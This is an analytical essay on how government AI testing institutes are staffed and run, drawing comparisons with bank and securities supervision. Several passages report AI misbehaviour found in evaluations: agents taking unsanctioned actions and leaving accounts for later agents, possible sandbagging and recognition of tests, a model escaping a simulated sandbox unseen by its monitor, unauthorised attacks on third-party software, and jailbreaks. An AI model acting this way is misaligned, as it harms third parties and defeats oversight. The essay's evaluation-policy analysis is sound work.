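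No agent broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that keeps a test away from AISI's other systems, so conventional security held. But AISI misjudged what newer models would do with access it had deliberately given them. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. An AI tester's experience can become misleading within a year, whereas the supervisors who went to the Little Rock thrifts in 1986 could immediately use what they had learned elsewhere.

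AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It had resumed most of its evaluations by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran with the internet off, but a setup error let the models start with more network access than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the error with the results.

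### How too few runs can make a model look safe

Suppose a regulator will restrict any model that can complete a certain attack. One model succeeds in 10% of runs when experts prepare the test well, but in only 2% when the testers use poor tools. If every run has the same chance p of success and no run affects another, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Runs | No success seen, good elicitation (10%) | No success seen, weak elicitation (2%) |
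|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 150 | Almost 0% | 5% |

Even a team with good tools would probably see no successes in five runs, and might call the model safe. The team with poor tools would need about 150 runs to be fairly sure of seeing one. More runs would not solve its main problem, because they would only give it a precise estimate of 2%, when the model can succeed five times as often with good tools.

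If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 60 straight failures to rule out a rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, as did 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1 in 35 is GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate, a tester who ran it ten times would have a 75% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but some of these were not, because one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used. A statistician who didn't know this would overestimate how much evidence the 43 runs provide.

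AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool for deciding during an evaluation when to stop testing. It tracks the range in which the model's true performance probably lies and ends testing when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the method. In AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores.

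Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems, science questions and writing tasks, so the savings may be smaller for long cyber tests. Successes in those tests may be rare, and a single one may be what the testers are looking for, so optstop requires extra data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. It can't correct for weak elicitation, because a model that consistently fails due to poor tools also produces a precise estimate.

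### Noticing when a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or may deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that six of its models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions it analysed from its coding agent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Models can evidently often tell tests from real work, though they sometimes suspect a test during real work.

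A tester can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the tasks that look most artificial may also be the ones that most tempt it to misbehave. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to establish from scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi notes that the model's results fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests and worries that it may have been sandbagging. The model could also just be slightly worse at biology.

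The test setting can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating it and reconstruct some of AISI's research activities. Realistic tests therefore need people who know what a real company's internal network looks like, as well as people who know the model.

Many testers rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. They conclude from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that help monitors do this are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics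 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Taylor and colleagues also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure describes the model as tested, but the 45% figure is more relevant if someone could train or persuade it not to refuse. A regulator that saw only one of these figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

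AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that companies typically use one frontier model to monitor another. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation, it missed 19% of the violations. When it also had GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, it missed 51%, possibly because plausible explanations in the reasoning misled it. OpenAI has not explained the result or published how many records it covers, so it may not apply more widely.

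No single profession covers all of this. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report on the same subject by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. A regulator can therefore consult AI company employees without hiring them, but it then needs staff who can tell when a company's expert is playing down a problem.

### Turning a result into a decision

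AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, bigger budgets or human help might make the models more capable. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company was small, with no human defenders and no cloud services. A hospital or a bank therefore can't decide what to do from a 100% success rate.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He added that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. That judgement requires knowledge of how real organisations defend themselves, which a machine learning specialist is unlikely to have.

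OpenAI defines its thresholds in advance. It judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber security and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and released the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. Fixed thresholds make it harder to explain away an awkward result. But when a company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it, a regulator needs staff who can check each step.

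### Who can judge safety work?

Regulators also have to judge whether a company's plan to make its model safer is good, and test scores alone can't settle that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experts agree on a related question, which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each of 135 AI-written proposals, then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores.

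At first, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all ratings, but it rose from 59% to 68% where researchers were strongly confident in their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

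| Who chose | Agreement with the expert labels on the 92 pairs |
|---|---|
| Other experienced researchers | 77% (estimated) |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low effort | 48% |
| Weakest frontier model tested | About 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The estimate for humans isn't exact. In many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined the scores of different people. In the 50 pairs they could check in the usual way, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. It was also the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would usually score above 50%. But Fable 5 improved when it had more time to reason, which suggests that its score was not all luck.

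With only 92 pairs, the weakest model could have scored 41% by guessing. Some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals changed.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the models nor the researchers in *TASTE* had enough resources to give a considered opinion. A regulator would spend much longer on a company's safety plan than these researchers spent on each proposal, so it might reach firmer judgements.

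The experiment included nobody from outside the field, so it can't show whether a lawyer or an accountant would have done worse. The recorded discussions provide a hint. In 17% of cases the researchers disagreed because one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% because both found it confusing. A careful lawyer could avoid some of those mistakes. A lawyer would do worse in the 23% of cases where they expected different technical outcomes, such as how well a method would work in new situations, and in the 9% where one of them didn't know about earlier research. A direct comparison would have safety researchers, other scientists and lawyers judge the same pairs, with equal time for discussion.

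Some safety work is easier to judge because researchers can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery, that public tests can detect. The agents' best methods significantly reduced those faults, including on a test held back from the agents. A regulator that can turn a disputed claim into a measurable one therefore relies less on judgement, though someone still has to decide whether the measurement captures the danger.

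### Where legal skill is needed

AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with developers (Country News, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. A regulator that could restrict a model would need lawyers at several points where AISI can rely on cooperation.

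A regulator most needs to know what access to demand. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A lawyer drafting a demand for access would have to specify which version of the model the company must provide, which filters it must turn off and which outside tools the testers may use. She would need a technical colleague to tell her that these details matter.

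Lawyers are also used to defining what someone is authorised to do. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a third party's software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks were much less common when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Whether the test was fair under the original wording is partly a legal question, since a company could argue that the tester never clearly forbade the attack.

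A company challenging a restriction in court would look for signs that the testers had chosen their evidence. For example, a tester who can stop at any time may stop when the result suits them. A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents this, and optstop records each decision to stop and the reason for it. The regulator would also have to explain why the result still matters despite known flaws, such as Zero Energy's mistaken starting point. Someone has to keep the transcripts, software and exact settings so that another expert can repeat the test.

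Lawyers could still focus an evaluation on the wrong question, as they did in the SEC's 2006 investigation of Madoff. An AI regulator run mainly by lawyers might check whether a company followed its published testing procedure but not whether the test could detect the danger.

### Which steps people can learn outside an AI company

| Step | Where people can learn it | What a developer's staff may know that others don't |
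|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm | Security agencies, laboratories, police | Which abilities the next model is likely to have |
| Elicitation | Practice on many models, academic research | The settings and software that suit their own model |
| Building tools and tasks | Software engineering, open-source test frameworks | How their own agents work |
| Securing the test | Computer security | How unreleased models have misbehaved |
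| Statistics | Any quantitative science | Little |
| Spotting awareness of a test | Machine learning research, reading transcripts | What the model saw in training |
| Decision and legal reasons | Government and legal practice | How quickly the company could fix a problem |

Practitioners are most worth hiring for elicitation and for spotting when a model has detected that it is being tested. But much of the knowledge in the last column concerns a particular company's current models, and someone who left that company two years ago may no longer have it. A tester who has spent those years evaluating every major model may know more. A regulator with the power to demand information could also get much of it from the company. A former insider would then be most useful for knowing what to ask for and noticing when the company leaves something out.

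## How government AI institutes are staffed and what they have found

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines frontier models. Britain has AISI. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department that the government has renamed twice since it opened as the AI Safety Institute. The EU has the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models.

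| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Less than a third of AISI's number | Over 140, of whom over 40 work on AI safety |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law |
| Power to order changes or impose fines | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

The three institutes differ in funding, powers and political support as well as in staff, so comparing them can't isolate what former industry employees contribute. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong at an institute that already has capable people.

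### Who works at AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast their technology was advancing. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. At about the same time, AISI described itself as having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

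Several of AISI's leaders had worked at the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Others on the staff had inspected weapons or worked in public health. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a technical specialist rather than a practitioner. He is a 25-year-old computer scientist who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

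Most offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice. Base salaries range from £39,850 to £74,605, and a technical allowance makes up the rest, nearly doubling the salary at the top grade.

AI companies pay far more than the institutes, and many institute staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. A well-paid company job could then act as what Brezis and Weiss call an implicit bribe. But a good AI researcher can get a high salary from several rival companies without doing any of them a favour, so each company has less influence over her. That influence would be greater if all the companies disliked tough testers.

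Turnover at the top has been high, though not because leaders moved to AI companies. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

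The best-documented conflict of interest at AISI was financial. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale probably cost him a great deal, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Staff must also follow the Civil Service Code, which sets general standards of conduct for British officials. As with the SEC's accountants, selling shares addresses financial interests but not habits or loyalties.

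### What AISI has found

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one session, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, but four AISI experts got it to do so by sending it thousands of automated questions. Davies's team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

The finding applies to every model, so it can't be used to rank the companies. It also doesn't show that AISI's staff are unusually good, since academics in Italy got bomb-related instructions out of a model with poetry. The time a team needs is more informative because it can be compared across models and years, if the attackers are equally skilled.

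Other results would invite suspicion if they came from a company. AISI compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. The AI Security Institute's website reports that the leading open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Every developer has an interest in that comparison, because governments might use it to justify restricting a rival.

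AISI tells companies about the flaws it finds, and Davies says they try to fix them and report back. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This confirms that the companies take some notice, but not how many flaws they fixed. Outsiders can't count the fixes because AISI keeps much of its research private.

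It is also unclear how much the companies tell AISI. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times article reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train and create the leading models. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but not their training. If so, AISI can test a finished model but has little evidence about why it behaves as it does.

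### Models that AISI could not test

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. AISI had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers at that time, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

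Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although American bodies had access. De Zoete told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, reportedly also without AISI testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes two explanations. Politico's sources said that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share the September models abroad until American authorities had tested them. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that the Mythos 5.1 decision suggested a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

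The exclusion was partial and temporary. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and later worked with an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But hiring could not have prevented the exclusion, because AISI's testers can't examine a model that a company withholds, whereas bank examiners can insist on seeing a bank's books.

The British government had already considered AISI's powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the minister's reply that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a chatbot that gives bad financial advice better than it suits a model that is dangerous before anyone has built a product with it.

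AISI has more influence over ministers than over companies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to work with AISI on new standards, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports, but he did not order them to.

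### CAISSI's money and staff

Published comparisons of the American and British institutes' funding disagree, mainly because they treat a government loan differently. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, counting only the $10 million a year that CAISSI gets from Congress. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's because it adds half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million. AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million, which is 8.8 times the smaller figure and 5.9 times the larger one.

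The New York Times article gives AISI's backing as £360 million. That would be more than five years of funding at its current rate, so it isn't directly comparable to CAISI's $10 million a year.

Many consider some of CAISI's staff among the strongest technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as intended. He joined in April 2024 with four other senior appointees, two from government and two from universities, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*.

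Yet in the reports where OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities, they credit CAISI with none. Both institutes have had former OpenAI staff in senior posts, so a lack of industry experience probably isn't the reason. CAISI has less money and fewer people, it may share its findings in confidence, and the companies choose which findings to publish. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how good CAISI's testers are, and better evidence that a few excellent people can't make up for a small budget.

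### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns resign after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company.

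His removal looks more like part of the government's dispute with Anthropic than the application of a rule about conflicts of interest. In February the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A government could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models, but his CV would have shown that job before he started. The administration also did not object to industry ties in general. Christiano kept his post, and President Trump's first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists.

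Burns could have stepped aside from decisions about Anthropic, but as director would then have had to sit out the most important case of the year, as Mary Jo White had to sit out many of the SEC's enforcement cases. That case arose in June, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut foreign users out of its two strongest models.

The episode may also discourage recruits. A company researcher considering a government job now has to think about whether the White House approves of her employer. She can't control that, and it may change while she is in the post. No records show how many people this has put off.

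Chris Fall, who took over, had managed research for the Navy, the Department of Energy and MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). In July the Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, but in November there still wasn't one.

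### What happened to CAISSI's findings

CAISSI kept testing models through these changes, but the public saw less of its work. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISSI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

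Unpublished assessments can still inform officials, but they seem to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. CAISSI had tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies have a legal duty to act on CAISSI's results. As with Silicon Valley Bank, staff could see a problem but did not decide the response.

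The White House has since become more involved with the centre. In October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage CAISSI. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, described a looser arrangement in which CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

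Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that access to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The halt to publication came before the reported move, while CAISSI was still an ordinary part of the Commerce Department. The new arrangement could give its testers more influence over decisions, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether those decisions followed the evidence.

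None of this is clearly regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a shift towards the industry's interests that results at least partly from the industry's own actions. Sacks and his allies argued for an industry-friendly approach, but the administration also restricted one of the largest companies. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a credible tester that can reassure customers and prevent sudden export bans, or it may expect influence over a tester whose funding it supported. The case is better evidence of political control, which rules on hiring from industry would not prevent.

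### The EU AI Office has powers but few testers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

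Some of the requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A lawyer can check whether a company has published a summary, but it takes a technical specialist to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. With these requests, the AI Office also relies on the company's own account, as the SEC's examiners relied on Madoff's. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, much as the SEC could have checked Madoff's account with the share depository.

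The office may struggle to do that often. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower count of 36 for the evaluation unit, and a researcher quoted in Dagens PS' Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models. The counts may differ because they were taken at different times or define the group differently.

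These figures don't show how many of the other hundred or so employees are lawyers, policy staff or technical specialists. A recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) gives some idea of what the office thinks it lacks. The office expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027 with technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Two of these four profiles are legal, although the number of posts for each is not fixed. The eight openings on the AI Security Institute's job board in October 2026 were for research and engineering. Unlike AISI, which has no legal decisions to defend, the office can fine companies and has to defend those fines in court.

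The researcher quoted in Dagens PS thinks supervising the strongest models will probably take more than 150 people. Even if all 40 new recruits joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80.

The AI Office struggles to recruit partly because EU pay scales are rigid and can't match AI companies' salaries. Its staff must also be EU citizens, and it faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI talent is very small. AISI can sometimes hire people of any nationality, and the head of its red team is American.

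The office makes up for some of this with outside expertise. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can help judge difficult results, but it is less suited to the daily work of preparing tests and reading transcripts, which needs people who do it all the time.

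The office has had its powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it is lenient. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wants the office to use its powers early, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A Commission official told the same outlet that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Both statements are compatible with the office bringing cases. If it hesitates, the reason could be its staff's sympathy for the industry, but it could also be pressure from the Trump administration, which has attacked EU penalties on American companies.

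### Officials who join AI companies

People also move from government to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence, has counted 98 former senior officials of the Biden administration who joined companies in the AI industry. It lists four of them at Anthropic, one from the Department of Homeland Security and three from the National Security Council. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, also joined Anthropic in 2025.

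The 98 include people at Meta and Amazon, which have many businesses besides AI. The project doesn't compare the total with the number of senior officials who left, and it acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some of the 98 out of government. The count shows that companies value former officials, but not whether any had been lenient in office.

Two more recent moves show why companies might want such people. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, went to OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI appoints ex-US Army secretary to national security role*). Both know how government makes decisions and who makes them,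 but neither had tested models for a living, so their moves are more like those of the EU officials who had worked in public affairs than those of bank examiners.

Christiano, Irving and Burns all worked at AI companies before joining an institute, and their technical knowledge was a large part of their value. Nobody has yet compared how such researchers treat their former employers' models with how they treat other companies' models, though Kubic and his co-authors made a similar comparison for accounts. AISI has the records for a rough version of this test. It could compare how long former OpenAI staff and their colleagues take to break the safeguards on each company's models, but it has so few former OpenAI staff that only a large difference would show.

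### What experts say about capture and staffing

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry might capture policy. The table gives the channels the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which issues governments take up | 15 |
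| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Managing what information reaches policymakers | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The revolving door is not among the six. The experts mainly worried about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Their answers are informed suspicions and don't measure how often any of this happens. Experts may also mention lobbying more readily than status because lobbying is easier to see.

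Several of the channels of capture could affect an institute that had never hired anyone from industry. The heads of three AI companies spoke to Sunak before he created AISI, which is a kind of agenda-setting, although a government tester does not obviously benefit them. AISI depends on companies for access to models and for information about how they were trained, so companies could influence it by controlling what it learns. An outside panel like the EU's could be exposed to academic capture if AI companies fund its members' laboratories.

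Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter ethics and transparency requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society groups. The case for expertise, like McCarty's argument about dependence on industry, supports hiring technical specialists, and also practitioners if an agency can't get that knowledge elsewhere.

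Others put more weight on an institute's position. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. A bill in Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks this would let CAISI do its current work a little better, but he would like it to be able to do what AISI does. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI has, and let CAISI license private bodies to audit models. CAISI would then need people who can tell a good audit from a poor one, a skill closer to supervisory experience than to breaking a chatbot.

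Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI to another department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The Departments of Energy and War have security expertise, but they also want to use AI. The Pentagon has quarreled with Anthropic over safeguards it wanted the company to loosen, so a tester inside that department might face pressure to treat a safeguard as a fault.

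### Recusal when only a few companies make the models

Rules that work for the SEC's accountants fit AI institutes badly. The SEC can give a KPMG client to a former Deloitte accountant because it has thousands of companies to review and many accountants to choose from. An AI institute might spend most of its time on models from four companies and hire half of its 20 best testers from them, two or three from each. Even if those ten had to avoid their former employers' models, however, the institute would still have 17 or 18 people for any one company, enough to cover the work.

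But the two or three absent people would be the ones who know that company's software and settings, which is the main reason to hire them. That knowledge may be out of date after two years, while the connected-examiner effect at the SEC was strongest for the first three to five years. A cooling-off period long enough to remove the bias could therefore leave their expertise out of date.

An institute could instead let a former employee advise on how to get the best performance out of the company's model, and have someone else choose the tests, read the results and write the conclusion. The former employee could still leave something out, much as connected examiners asked fewer questions. A colleague who had worked at a rival company might notice, so it would help to hire from several companies. AISI could do this with its present staff. An institute of CAISSI's size might have only one person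 who has worked at a given company, and nobody else who could tell what she had missed.

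## Expert evaluators placed inside banks and AI companies

An institute with only one or two people who know a company well could learn more by placing its own experts inside the company or by relying on someone else's experts. American bank regulators have long kept staff inside the largest banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six outside researchers desks, company computers and access to internal systems, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. But those researchers don't work for a regulator, and Anthropic chose them.

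### What resident examiners do

A resident examiner works for a regulator and is assigned full time to one large bank, usually with an office on its premises. She reads the risk reports that go to the bank's managers, questions the people who wrote them, and plans closer inspections of anything that worries her. Her team tells the bank in writing what to fix, and its findings affect the bank's rating. The bank must show her the records she asks for. It can dispute a finding or appeal a rating, but it can't dismiss her or rewrite her report.

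Banks pay for much of this supervision. The OCC gets almost all its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't stop paying after a bad report. Examiners' reports are also confidential by law, so a bank can share commercial secrets with examiners without revealing them to its rivals. The public normally learns what examiners found only after a bank has collapsed.

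Beyhaghi and colleagues found that nearby examiners depart further from what public data predict, which suggests that being close gives them information, though they may not use it. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left data on the trading out of its reports, and that the OCC had not noticed when some monthly reports stopped arriving.

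### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Columbia finance professor and former banker David Beim to review how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that many thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had done less to find problems and press for corrections. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors. One person described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

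Beim relied on what colleagues said about one another after a disaster, so his evidence has the same weaknesses as that of other inquiries. But he was describing habits, which staff could observe directly, and he had the president's support. He recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists hired afterwards, was a lawyer who had worked for banks, which makes her a practitioner. She joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it bases such decisions on performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance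 was not a law or regulation, without settling whose account was right.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica, a news organisation, and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one extract, her team discusses a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander improve its capital position. The senior official on the team called the deal "legal but shady" and planned to challenge Goldman about it. The challenge at the meeting was mild, and a colleague then suggested reassuring Goldman that questions weren't criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals.

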